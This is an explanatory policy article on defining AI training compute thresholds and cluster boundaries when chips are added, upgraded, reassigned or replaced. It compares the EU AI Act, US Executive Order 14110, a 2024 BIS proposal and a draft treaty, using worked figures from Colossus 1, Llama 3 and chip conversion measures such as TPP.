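# Defining compute thresholds when AI training hardware is added, upgraded, reassigned or replaced

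## Compute thresholds and the ways training hardware changes

A compute threshold is a legal limit stated as an amount of computing. AI developers and data-centre operators above the limit have extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing a model for dangerous abilities. Operators add chips, retire broken ones, replace old ones with faster ones and lease whole buildings to other companies, sometimes while a model is still in training. Anyone who drafts or applies a threshold therefore has to decide which chips count, on what date, and when to count again.

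Training gives an AI model its abilities. The developer feeds the model large amounts of text, images or other data, and after each batch a program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A training run is one such process from start to finish. For the largest models, a run lasts weeks or months. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state. If training stops, it can resume from a checkpoint on the same chips or on different ones.

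Training an AI model consists almost entirely of arithmetic on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store fractions. Each operation is called a FLOP. AI chips carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google designs its own type, the TPU. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, can reach 989 trillion operations per second (FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic. Even at that speed, a single H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations, so developers link thousands of chips through a fast network into a cluster and divide the work among them.

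Regulators care about the number of operations used to train a model because it gives them an easy first estimate of which models deserve attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using it as an "initial filter". Models that take more operations to train tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, but can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model. A cloud provider can help check the total without seeing the developer's secrets. Because computing costs money, a high threshold also excludes small developers.

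Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for risk because better algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations. They would therefore use the threshold to decide whom to examine, and the results of the examination to decide which safeguards to require. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) find that the proxy has weakened, partly because newer models gain ability from extra computation when they answer questions. They still consider it the best measure available before a model's release, and suggest using it to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models. Such a filter can tolerate small measurement errors, but it is less reliable when a cluster doubles in capacity and nobody is required to measure compute again.

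### Run thresholds and cluster thresholds

The EU's AI Act sets a run threshold, which applies to the total operations used to train one model. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a run threshold of 10^26 operations. It also set a cluster threshold, which applied to the capacity of a connected set of chips, at 10^20 operations per second. Heim and Koessler note that the cluster threshold covered merely possessing the machines, which can run finished models as well as train new ones.

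The total compute used in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run, added up over every stage of the run. None of these factors can be negative, so the total, like a car's mileage, can stop rising but never fall. A cluster's capacity depends only on the chips in it at the time of counting, so it drops when chips are removed.

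Heim and Koessler give a worked figure for the Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100. It performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, such as 53,000 chips for one week or 5,300 chips for ten. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The share of peak performance that a run achieves is its utilisation.

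A training run can exceed the EU limit even though the cluster it runs on is below the American one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B, Meta's language model with 405 billion parameters. That is nearly four times the EU limit of 10^25. The run used at most 16,384 H100s, at 38 to 43 percent utilisation, from a cluster of about 24,600. The whole cluster has a peak capacity of 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a quarter of the limit in the American order. A smaller cluster needs more time to reach the same total. At the speed Meta reports for the main configuration, 400 trillion operations per second per chip, 16,384 chips pass 10^25 FLOP in just under eighteen days.

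### How hardware changes

Four kinds of change matter for a threshold, and they affect the two measures differently.

| Change | Capacity of the cluster | Total of a run in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Adding chips | Rises | Grows faster |
| Removing chips, or losing them to failure | Falls | Grows more slowly, or pauses |
| Upgrading to faster chips | Rises, even if the number of chips stays the same | Grows faster |
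| Reassigning chips to another task or user | Stays the same | Stops growing from those chips, and keeps what they have already done |

Replacing a broken chip with an identical one combines a removal and an addition, leaving total capacity unchanged. Any of these changes can involve a few chips at a time over months or thousands of chips in a few days.

Gradual hardware change is a daily part of training. Meta reported in 2024 that its engineers counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of the Llama 3 405B run, more than eight a day. They had planned 47 of these for maintenance and updates. They attributed about 78 percent of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including 148 caused by faulty GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a larger, recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, again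 with 78 percent due to hardware. If each server holds eight GPUs, as Meta's did for Llama 3, that is about nine interruptions a day.

A restart fixes some faults, so not every interruption puts a new chip into the cluster. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes replacement more explicitly. K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, was trained on 480 GPUs across 60 servers, with four more servers in reserve. When hardware failed, which happened almost every week, the engineers replaced the failed server with one from the reserve and restarted the job from the latest checkpoint, so the same run continued on a slightly different set of machines.

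Large sites also grow in stages. Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built to train its Grok models. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in the research group's directory of data centres, gives the site's capacity at each stage in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same capacity. The site had 25,000 in August 2024 and 100,000 by 2 September. By February 2025 it had 200,000, from a mix of H100s and newer H200s. In July xAI added 30,000 B200s, which are newer still, and the estimate rose to 276,000 H100-equivalents.

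The cluster's first big step, to 100,000 H100s, gave it a capacity of 9.89 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That was about one percent below the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold in the executive order, which was then still in force, and fewer than 1,200 additional chips would have reached it. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk's post announcing the first 100,000 chips also promised a doubling within months, so the company knew from the start that this configuration was temporary.

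xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives the doubling time as 92 days, but the two milestones in Epoch AI's record are 168 days apart. The figures may refer to different events, perhaps the installation of the chips in one case and the first public evidence that they were working in the other. If a duty begins on the day a cluster passes a limit, this discrepancy could change its start date by more than two months.

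Capacity at Colossus 1 has also gone down. Epoch AI lowered its estimate to 209,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 and raised it back to 276,000 in November. Satellite images from September show that the operator had removed some of the chillers. Epoch AI infers capacity partly from cooling equipment, so the dip probably reflects chips that the site temporarily could not cool, which may have stayed in their racks. If there had been a threshold at 250,000, Colossus 1 would have gone above it, below it and above it again in less than four months, at least if only chips that could run were counted.

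The site's hardware was then suddenly reassigned. On 6 May 2026, SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would get access to the site and its more than 220,000 GPUs. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the deal covered all of the site's capacity, would take effect within the month and would serve Claude's paying subscribers. Serving subscribers suggests that the GPUs would be used more to run finished models than to train new ones.

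Accounts differ on why SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes Musk's explanation that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company had struggled with delays in the links to two other campuses, an ageing network and a mixture of chip generations. In either case, the cluster's capacity stayed at 276,000 H100-equivalents while its user, and probably its purpose, changed. Chips used only to answer subscribers' questions still count towards a cluster's capacity, but they add nothing to a training run's total compute.

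Colossus 1 is not unusual among the largest data centres. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Prometheus site grew in several steps from about 92,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to about 760,000 in late May 2026. An assessment made in October 2025 would have covered about an eighth of the site's later computing capacity.

Bloomberg's report suggests that mixing types of chip can cause problems. This is because every chip usually has to finish a training step before any can begin the next, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind and Google Research published in April 2026, describes a method that loosens this constraint. The method divides a run among several groups of chips, or "learners", and each learner trains its own copy of the model on its own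 share of the data. A central program collects pieces of the copies as they become ready, merges them with more weight for learners that have processed more data, and sends the result back. It does not wait for slow or broken learners, so a learner can drop out, return later or use a different type of chip.

In one experiment, the team ran four learners on one generation of TPU and four on another. (The paper's text gives the generations as v5e and v5p, but its results table and Google DeepMind's announcement give v6e and v5p.) The slowest learners trailed the fastest by 18 percent, and the team added a further 10 percent of artificial variation. The model averaged 55.3 on text benchmarks and 37.0 on vision benchmarks, compared with 54.4 and 37.6 when every learner had to wait for the others. The model was small, with 2 billion parameters, and was trained on 26 billion tokens (fragments of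 words or images). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run used about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/30,000 of the EU threshold. The experiment shows that mixing TPU generations works, but not how well it works in a run large enough to regulate.

Google presents Decoupled DiLoCo as a practical method. In the announcement for general readers, Douillard (2026) points out that new chips do not reach every site at once, and reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States.

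A second experiment in the paper is more directly relevant to run thresholds because it added chips while holding the total number of operations constant. The team started with four learners and raised the number at intervals to as many as sixteen, to imitate spare capacity that becomes free at night. With the largest additions, the run finished in 62 percent of the original time, at about the same quality. A developer who adds chips to train a bigger model or to train on more data will raise the total, but the increase comes from the larger training plan. The extra chips count toward a cluster threshold in either case.

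### The drafting problem

Suppose two operators each have a cluster of 60,000 H100s, with a capacity of 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, below a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. Both switch to a chip that is twice as fast. The first operator replaces 1,200 chips a week and finishes after fifty weeks. The second shuts its cluster down and replaces all the chips within seven days. Both end up with 60,000 new chips and a capacity of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

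The change to the second cluster is obvious. The first cluster crosses the limit in week 35, when an ordinary delivery raises its capacity from 9.97 × 10^19 to 1.01 × 10^20. No delivery adds more than about 2 percent, so an inspector who compares each week with the week before will see nothing remarkable. Comparing the last day with the first will show that capacity has doubled and all the original chips are gone.

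Suppose the regulator had decided on the first day that both clusters fell outside the rule. The drafter has to be able to say whether that decision still holds a year later and, if it lapsed, which delivery ended it. The owner, building and network may stay the same throughout in both cases, so they do not help answer this. A training run raises a milder version of the problem. If a developer trains one model on the gradually changing cluster all year, the computation done by retired chips still counts toward the total, but it is unclear whether computation done by chips that arrived after the start belongs to the same run.

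How a compute threshold applies when training hardware changes depends on the rule's scope, meaning the hardware or computation that counts towards the threshold. A drafter can define scope in two basic ways.

Under a fixed scope, the hardware or computation that counts is decided once, at installation, purchase, licensing or the start of a run. Later additions, removals, upgrades and reassignments do not change what counts.

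Under a current-configuration scope, each assessment covers the hardware as it stands, or as its operator uses it, at that time. The result can change when the hardware changes.

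## Choosing what to count and where a cluster ends

Before choosing between fixed and current-configuration scope, a drafter has to define the object whose computing the regulator adds up. It can be a model's training run, a physical cluster, the developer, the capacity supplied to one customer, or the chips acquired in a given period. A single delivery of chips can change the result for some of these objects without affecting the others.

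### What the rule regulates

A rule about training runs counts computation model by model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) cites the EU's AI Act, which counts "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training". Only the operations that chips perform for that model count, so a hardware upgrade raises the total only if the developer uses it for a larger training run.

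It is harder to decide where one model stops and another begins. Casper and colleagues point out that two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), and they suggest that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or "model families". Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model and then 6 × 10^23 to fine-tune each of two versions. Each version takes 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP including the base model's training, which is under the EU threshold of 10^25, but the whole family takes 1.02 × 10^25, which is over it.

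When the count covers a physical cluster, adding, removing or upgrading hardware changes the result, but reassigning the hardware, as when Anthropic took over Colossus 1, does not.

A developer-level rule adds up the computing that one company uses across its sites. Moving a job from the company's own chips to rented ones leaves that sum unchanged, and buying chips need not change it until they run. A merger or a joint project can change the sum immediately, because it changes who the developer is. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends to produce a finished system, including the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs help to train the final one, but their definition of development excludes buying hardware. They also recommend a separate threshold for cost. An upgrade could affect whether a developer crosses that threshold even when the number of operations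 stays the same, since new chips may do the same work for less money.

Cloud providers rent out computing, so a rule for them can count the capacity each customer gets. Reassignment matters most under such a rule. Reassigning Colossus 1 to Anthropic would have raised Anthropic's count by the cluster's full capacity, even though no chips moved. But each provider sees only its own contracts, so the rule can miss a customer's total capacity. A customer that rents 40,000 H100s from each of three providers has 1.19 × 10^20 FLOP/s in total, but each provider supplies no more than 4 × 10^19.

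Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. Under the interim test, a model counted only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster with a capacity of at least 10^20 FLOP/s. A customer could therefore avoid meeting the test by using a slightly smaller cluster for slightly longer. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, which is about 1 percent below the capacity threshold, passes 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40 percent utilisation.

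Export controls often count chips as they are shipped. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip shipments to most countries (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the government announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime (Steptoe, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*). A later draft set its tiers by planned computing capacity, with special treatment for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (Tom's Hardware, *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*). Bloomberg Government reported in March 2026 that the Commerce Department had withdrawn that draft too (*US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*).

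A count of acquisitions rises with every purchase and doesn't fall when chips retire, so replacement looks like growth. In the earlier example, one operator replaces 1,200 chips a week and the other replaces all its chips within seven days. Both acquire 60,000 chips over the year. Under a limit of 20,000 chips per quarter, the first operator never acquires more than 15,600 in a quarter, while the second acquires three times the limit. The count also excludes chips that an operator already owns, even if it moves them all into one building.

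### Which chips belong together

Any rule that counts capacity also needs an aggregation rule to determine which separate chips, sites or customers to add together. *Computational Grids* (2025) conventionally describes a cluster as computers on a fast local network, designed to be used as one resource and controlled by a single administrator. Its criteria are therefore network speed, joint operation and something close to common ownership, and regulators often add location. In a small computer room, all four criteria identify the same cluster, but on a large and changing site they can identify different ones.

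Location is the easiest to check, and it doesn't change when an operator upgrades the chips. But operators decide how many buildings to put up, and "data centre" has no standard size. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a single data centre made of five buildings, each drawing around 30 megawatts and containing four halls. The data centre is part of a larger cluster. The same chips therefore belong to a unit of 30, 150 or 1,000 megawatts, depending on whether the drafter writes "building", "data centre" or "cluster".

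Network speed is closer to what matters for training, because chips working on one model usually have to exchange results constantly. But the drafter has to specify whether speed is measured per cable or per chip. The same paper compares systems with 50 and 100 gigabytes per second for each GPU, which is 400 and 800 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Suppose a single 400 Gbit/s cable joins two buildings of 50,000 chips each. The cable is as fast as one GPU's connection in the slower of those systems, but shared among 50,000 chips it gives each of them only 8 megabits per second. The two buildings could easily count as one cluster if speed is measured per cable, but would fall far short if it is measured per chip. Under a speed test, new network equipment can also merge two clusters without anyone adding a chip.

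Under a test of joint operation, chips belong to the same cluster if they work on the same job. This test includes distant machines that train one model together, which a location test would miss. Google, for example, trained a model on machines in four regions of the United States. However, the cluster can change from one day to the next as the operator assigns new work, and a regulator would depend mostly on the operator's own logs to know which chips were working together.

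A common-ownership rule groups chips by the company that owns them, so an owner can't avoid a threshold by dividing its chips among subsidiaries. Export controls already use a version of this rule to decide who needs a licence. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the requirement covers any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a listed group of countries that includes China, wherever the company itself is. Ownership works less well for adding up chips, since an owner that has leased out its machines may have no access to them. Casper and colleagues group by partnership instead. Their "developer" can include several legal entities that formally work together, so partners can't stay below the limit by splitting a model's training between them. This definition wouldn't cover partners without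 a formal agreement.

### The cluster clause in Executive Order 14110

The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its location and total computing power. Its interim definition covered only clusters whose machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and had a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI".

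The first condition limited the count to a single site but left "site" undefined. In the second, "transitively" means that if machine A is linked to B and B to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a cable between them. Thousands of racks connected only through shared switches therefore form one cluster, but two groups of machines joined only by a slow link are separate clusters. The clause left unclear whether 100 Gbit/s applied to each cable, each machine or each chip.

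A regulator can calculate the "theoretical maximum" by multiplying the number of chips by their rated peak, without measuring utilisation. But a chip can have more than one rated peak. The law firm Morrison Foerster estimated in *The AI Executive Order* that the clause would cover a cluster of around 50,000 H100s, using Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. That figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the peak is 989 trillion, and it takes about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold. Colossus 1, with its first 100,000 H100s, was therefore just below the threshold if sparsity is excluded and at nearly double it if sparsity is included.

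The words "for training AI" leave a smaller doubt, because an operator might argue that a cluster used only to answer customers' questions has no capacity for training. But the clause measures what the machines could do in theory, so it is probably better read as having covered any cluster able to train AI.

A cluster was covered only if it met all three conditions, so an operator could avoid coverage with a slower link, a separate site or slightly fewer chips. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build clusters just below the limit, much as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just under export restrictions.

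### The 2024 reporting proposal

The order required the Commerce Department to replace the interim definition with its own. BIS published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It kept 10^20 but dropped the words "single datacenter", raised the network speed to 300 Gbit/s and specified that capacity be measured "without sparsity". A note added that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which removed another possible twofold discrepancy in the count.

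Without the reference to a single data centre, only network speed limited how far a cluster could extend, so a fast enough link would have joined two sites in different cities into one cluster. The higher speed requirement would have excluded some clusters that met the order's test, such as one with 200 Gbit/s connections. The phrase about sparsity meant that the lower of the disputed figures for Colossus 1 applied.

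BIS also changed the reporting trigger from a continuing state to an event. The order applied to anyone who "possessed" a large cluster, while the proposed rule applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. An operator who swaps 1,200 chips a week would have had to decide whether the delivery that crossed the limit counted as "developing" a cluster. It probably did, since BIS asked companies in its explanation to report additions and changes, but BIS didn't state this in the rule itself.

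Companies would have notified BIS every quarter of their plans for the following six months. For example, xAI's notice due on 15 October 2024 would have covered plans up to 15 April 2025, including the doubling of Colossus 1 that the company completed by February. BIS would have learned of the expansion while the cluster was still below the limit. A company that later had nothing to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting, so a brief dip below the threshold would not have ended its obligation. BIS thought that at most fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

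The proposal never took effect. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and the executive order behind it was revoked about three months later. The proposal would have added a § 702.7 to the federal regulations, but in July 2026 Part 702 still ended at § 702.6 in eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition.

### The covered chip cluster

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much stricter definition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty would halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22 FLOP. To prevent secret training, governments would have to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility open to inspection.

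A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory. That is about 1/6,300 of the executive order's capacity threshold. The team worked backwards from the limits on training to choose this number. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed the threshold by accident.

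Scher and colleagues count chips as part of the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between separate machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if their network lets them perform workloads together. They chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. An operator who wants two groups of chips counted as separate clusters must therefore fail all three tests, whereas failing one is enough under the executive order, which requires all of its tests to be met.

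A drawback of this definition is that it can count unrelated machines as one cluster. One of the draft's examples is three servers with eight H100s each "residing in the same building", with no mention of a network or an owner. Three small companies that each keep one such server in the same commercial data centre would therefore together have a covered cluster. The draft places its duties on governments, which would have to work out which company is responsible for the cluster.

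The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in sixteen H100s. The team included it to make it harder to spread illegal training over many small sets of chips. It also means that an upgrade can bring a set of chips under the definition without making it faster. Nvidia's H200 performs arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Ten H100s fall below both limits. If their owner replaces them with ten H200s, the computing capacity stays the same, but the memory rises to 1,410 gigabytes and the definition covers the set.

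The text leaves a small gap at exactly 16 H100-equivalents, the size of two ordinary eight-chip servers. The definition covers sets above 16, while the article that lets small stocks go unmonitored describes them as having less than 16.

### Four changes under three definitions

The three definitions react differently to events that are routine in a data centre.

| What the operator does | Executive Order 14110 | 2024 proposal | Covered chip cluster |
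|---|---|---|---|
| Unplugs a rack but leaves it in the room | Rack drops out if disconnected from the network; unclear if only the power is off | Same as the order | Rack still counts |
| Links a second building | Adds it if both are one "datacenter" and the link exceeds 100 Gbit/s | Adds it if the link exceeds 300 Gbit/s | Adds it if bandwidth exceeds 25 Gbit/s or the chips can work together |
| Leases out half the chips | No change while the network stays whole | Same as the order | No change |
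| Puts spare chips in storage | Spares don't count | Spares don't count | Spares count with any chips in the same place |

An operator just above the limit can drop below it by disconnecting one rack. A cluster of 101,120 H100s has a capacity just above 10^20 FLOP/s without sparsity. Disconnecting a rack of 32 lowers this to 9.998 × 10^19, so the cluster no longer meets the order's definition, even though a technician could reconnect the rack the same afternoon. A drafter can close this gap by also counting chips that the operator could connect within a stated number of days. The draft treaty doesn't need this wording because it counts chips in the same place as one cluster, whether or not they are connected. It also treats broken and surplus chips as working until its inspectors have certified their destruction.

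Linking buildings makes the largest difference under the 2024 proposal. Two buildings with 60,000 H100s each have 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s per building, and neither is reportable alone. If a 400 Gbit/s link joins them, they become one cluster of 1.19 × 10^20 FLOP/s on the per-cable reading. Under the executive order, the same link matters only if the two buildings count as a single data centre, as the five-building site suggests they sometimes might. Under the draft treaty, each building is covered even without the link, so linking matters only for small stocks, such as two offices with ten H100s each.

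Suppose the operator has 120,000 H100s in one building and leases half of them to another company. None of the three definitions mentions who uses the chips, so the cluster keeps its full capacity. The outcome under the two American texts may change if the tenant insists on a separate network for security. If the operator removes the cables between the halves, there are two clusters of 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s each, and neither has to be reported. If the operator separates the halves only in software, the cables remain, and neither text specifies whether the halves still count as connected. It is also unclear whether the tenant "possesses" a cluster it rents. A drafter concerned with who can train a large model would do better to count capacity by customer, at least in addition to counting it by physical cluster.

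The difference in purpose is clearest in how the two rules treat spare chips. Under the executive order, reserve servers like those kept for the K2 run count if they are already on the fast network, but not if they are still in their boxes. That is reasonable for a rule meant to tell the government where the large working clusters are. The draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from assembling a hidden cluster, so unconnected chips matter too, because someone could connect them later. Its definition covers a pallet of twenty-four H100s stored in a warehouse without power or a network connection.

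## Converting different chips to one measure

A limit on the number of chips works only while all the chips are alike. The two operators who replace 60,000 H100s still have 60,000 chips afterwards, so a limit of 80,000 chips would never apply to them, even though their capacity has doubled. At Colossus 1, the 30,000 B200s that xAI added in July 2025 raised the chip count by 15 percent but Epoch AI's estimate of capacity by 38 percent. To total the capacity of a mixed cluster, a drafter needs a property that every chip has and a precise way to measure it.

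### Peak speed

The obvious measure is speed. Manufacturers publish each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and anyone can add these figures. A hall with 10,000 H100s at 989 trillion FLOP/s each and 5,000 newer chips at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s each has a combined peak capacity of 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Conversion is difficult because one chip has several peaks, as with sparsity under the executive order. The chip maker Qualcomm (2025) describes sparse ratings and dense ones, which leave sparsity out, as the two common ways of measuring AI performance. The peak also depends on the number format, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. According to Erben and colleagues, halving the length typically doubles the operations per second on the same hardware, so an H100 can perform about 1,978 trillion 8-bit operations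 per second. Executive Order 14110 set a limit of 10^20 operations per second without naming a format. About 101,000 H100s reach that limit in 16-bit arithmetic, but about 50,600 are enough in 8-bit.

A rule based on peak speed therefore has to name the format and exclude sparsity. The compliance officer also needs the manufacturer's data sheet for the exact version of the chip, because Nvidia has sold the H100 in several versions with different speeds. The figure of 989 trillion is for the SXM version, which Scher and colleagues name in their draft treaty. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same figure in a worked example.

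### Total processing performance

US export controls allow for the number format by multiplying speed by bit length. The result is a chip's total processing performance, or TPP. The Federal Register (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step, a multiplication followed by an addition, counts as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. In practice, TPP is usually the data-sheet speed in trillions multiplied by the number of bits:

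- An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824.
- A newer chip with 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic scores 2,250 × 16 = 36,000.

The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but the numbers are half as long, so its score is still 15,824. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. The formula uses dense performance and the highest speed the manufacturer claims.

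BIS introduced TPP in October 2023 to replace an earlier measure, "bits x TOPS". Companies had complained that they couldn't tell what counted as an operation. BIS considered publishing a guide to the calculation but simplified the formula instead, as it explains in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

Taking the highest score can overstate what a chip adds to training. Suppose a chip designed mainly to run finished models reaches 12,000 trillion operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic but only 2,250 trillion in 16-bit. Its TPP is 48,000, but a developer who trains in 16-bit gets no more from it than from the chip that scores 36,000.

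A limit on each chip's TPP also leaves buyers free to use a larger number of weaker chips. In 2023, BIS added a second test, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one. The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. A cluster threshold doesn't need the density test, because it adds up the performance of all the chips. The order's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, read as 16-bit arithmetic, equals 1.6 billion TPP.

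### H100-equivalents

H100-equivalents express the same quantity in a unit that is easier to picture. The newer chip counts as 36,000 ÷ 15,824, or about 2.28, H100s. If an operator replaces 60,000 H100s one for one with that chip, the measures change as follows.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 1.35 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
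| Total TPP | 949 million | 2.16 billion |
| H100-equivalents | 60,000 | 136,500 |

At 1,200 replacements a week, this cluster passes 10^20 FLOP/s in week 27. In the earlier example, where the new chip was exactly twice as fast as an H100, it passed that level in week 35. A modest difference in the conversion rate can therefore move the start of a duty by two months.

The conversion rate isn't always obvious. Epoch AI's total of 276,000 for Colossus 1 implies that each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. At a rate of 2.28, the same chips would add up to about 268,000. A legal definition should therefore fix the unit as a number. Scher and colleagues give two numbers, defining an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic "or" a TPP of 15,824. Both give the same result for most chips, but the chip specialized for 4-bit arithmetic described above counts as 2.3 H100s by speed and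 3.0 by TPP. The draft treaty measures a cluster by adding up TPP, so the higher figure would probably apply.

### When an upgrade changes the number format

New hardware can also change the arithmetic a developer uses for training. Nvidia's H100 supports 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and the A100 doesn't, so a developer who moves a run from A100s to H100s can switch part of the work to 8-bit. The total compute counted under the rule then depends on how the rule treats 8-bit operations.

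Take a run of 6 × 10^25 operations, half of them in 16-bit arithmetic and half, after an upgrade, in 8-bit.

- The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The total is 6 × 10^25.
- A rule that converts to 16-bit equivalents counts each 8-bit operation as half. The total is 3 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 = 4.5 × 10^25.
- Scher and colleagues take whichever of these two figures is higher, here 6 × 10^25.

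All three totals are above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, but whether a smaller run exceeds it could depend on the counting method. For a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations split in the same way, the equal count is above the threshold, but the converted count is 9 × 10^24, which is below it. The draft treaty's use of the higher figure matters most when a developer uses longer numbers. If the second half of the larger run used 32-bit arithmetic, the converted total would be 9 × 10^25, and the treaty would use that instead.

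Erben and colleagues make the best argument for counting 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally. They report that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. If ability depends much more on the number of operations than on their precision, a rule that uses compute as a sign of ability shouldn't discount lower-precision operations. They apply the same reasoning to experimental models that replace most multiplications with much simpler operations, and would count the operations the chips actually perform.

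Because 8-bit and 16-bit operations count equally, a developer can reach a run threshold sooner by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, without adding a chip. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s need 29 days to pass 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, but only about 15 days in 8-bit. The cluster's TPP is the same in both cases.

The guidelines let a developer calculate the total from the number of chips, time, peak speed and utilisation. A developer who switches to 8-bit operations can easily keep using the 16-bit peak by mistake. Each 8-bit operation then counts as half, and the 6 × 10^25 run comes out at 4.5 × 10^25. The error may go unnoticed because 4.5 × 10^25 is the correct answer under a different rule. The guidelines accept estimates within 30 percent of the reported figure, but here that range reaches only 5.85 × 10^25, which is below the actual total.

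The format may vary within a stage of training or between two jobs on the same chip. When the records don't separate such jobs, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the shortest format, which may overstate the total but is unlikely to understate it.

### Why a rule may need a memory limit

Some upgrades improve a chip without changing its peak speed. Replacing H100s with H200s, as in the ten-chip example, adds memory but leaves the cluster's FLOP/s, TPP and H100-equivalents unchanged. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a November 2026 export rule with a limit of 12 million TPP. That limit corresponds to about 750 chips of either type, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

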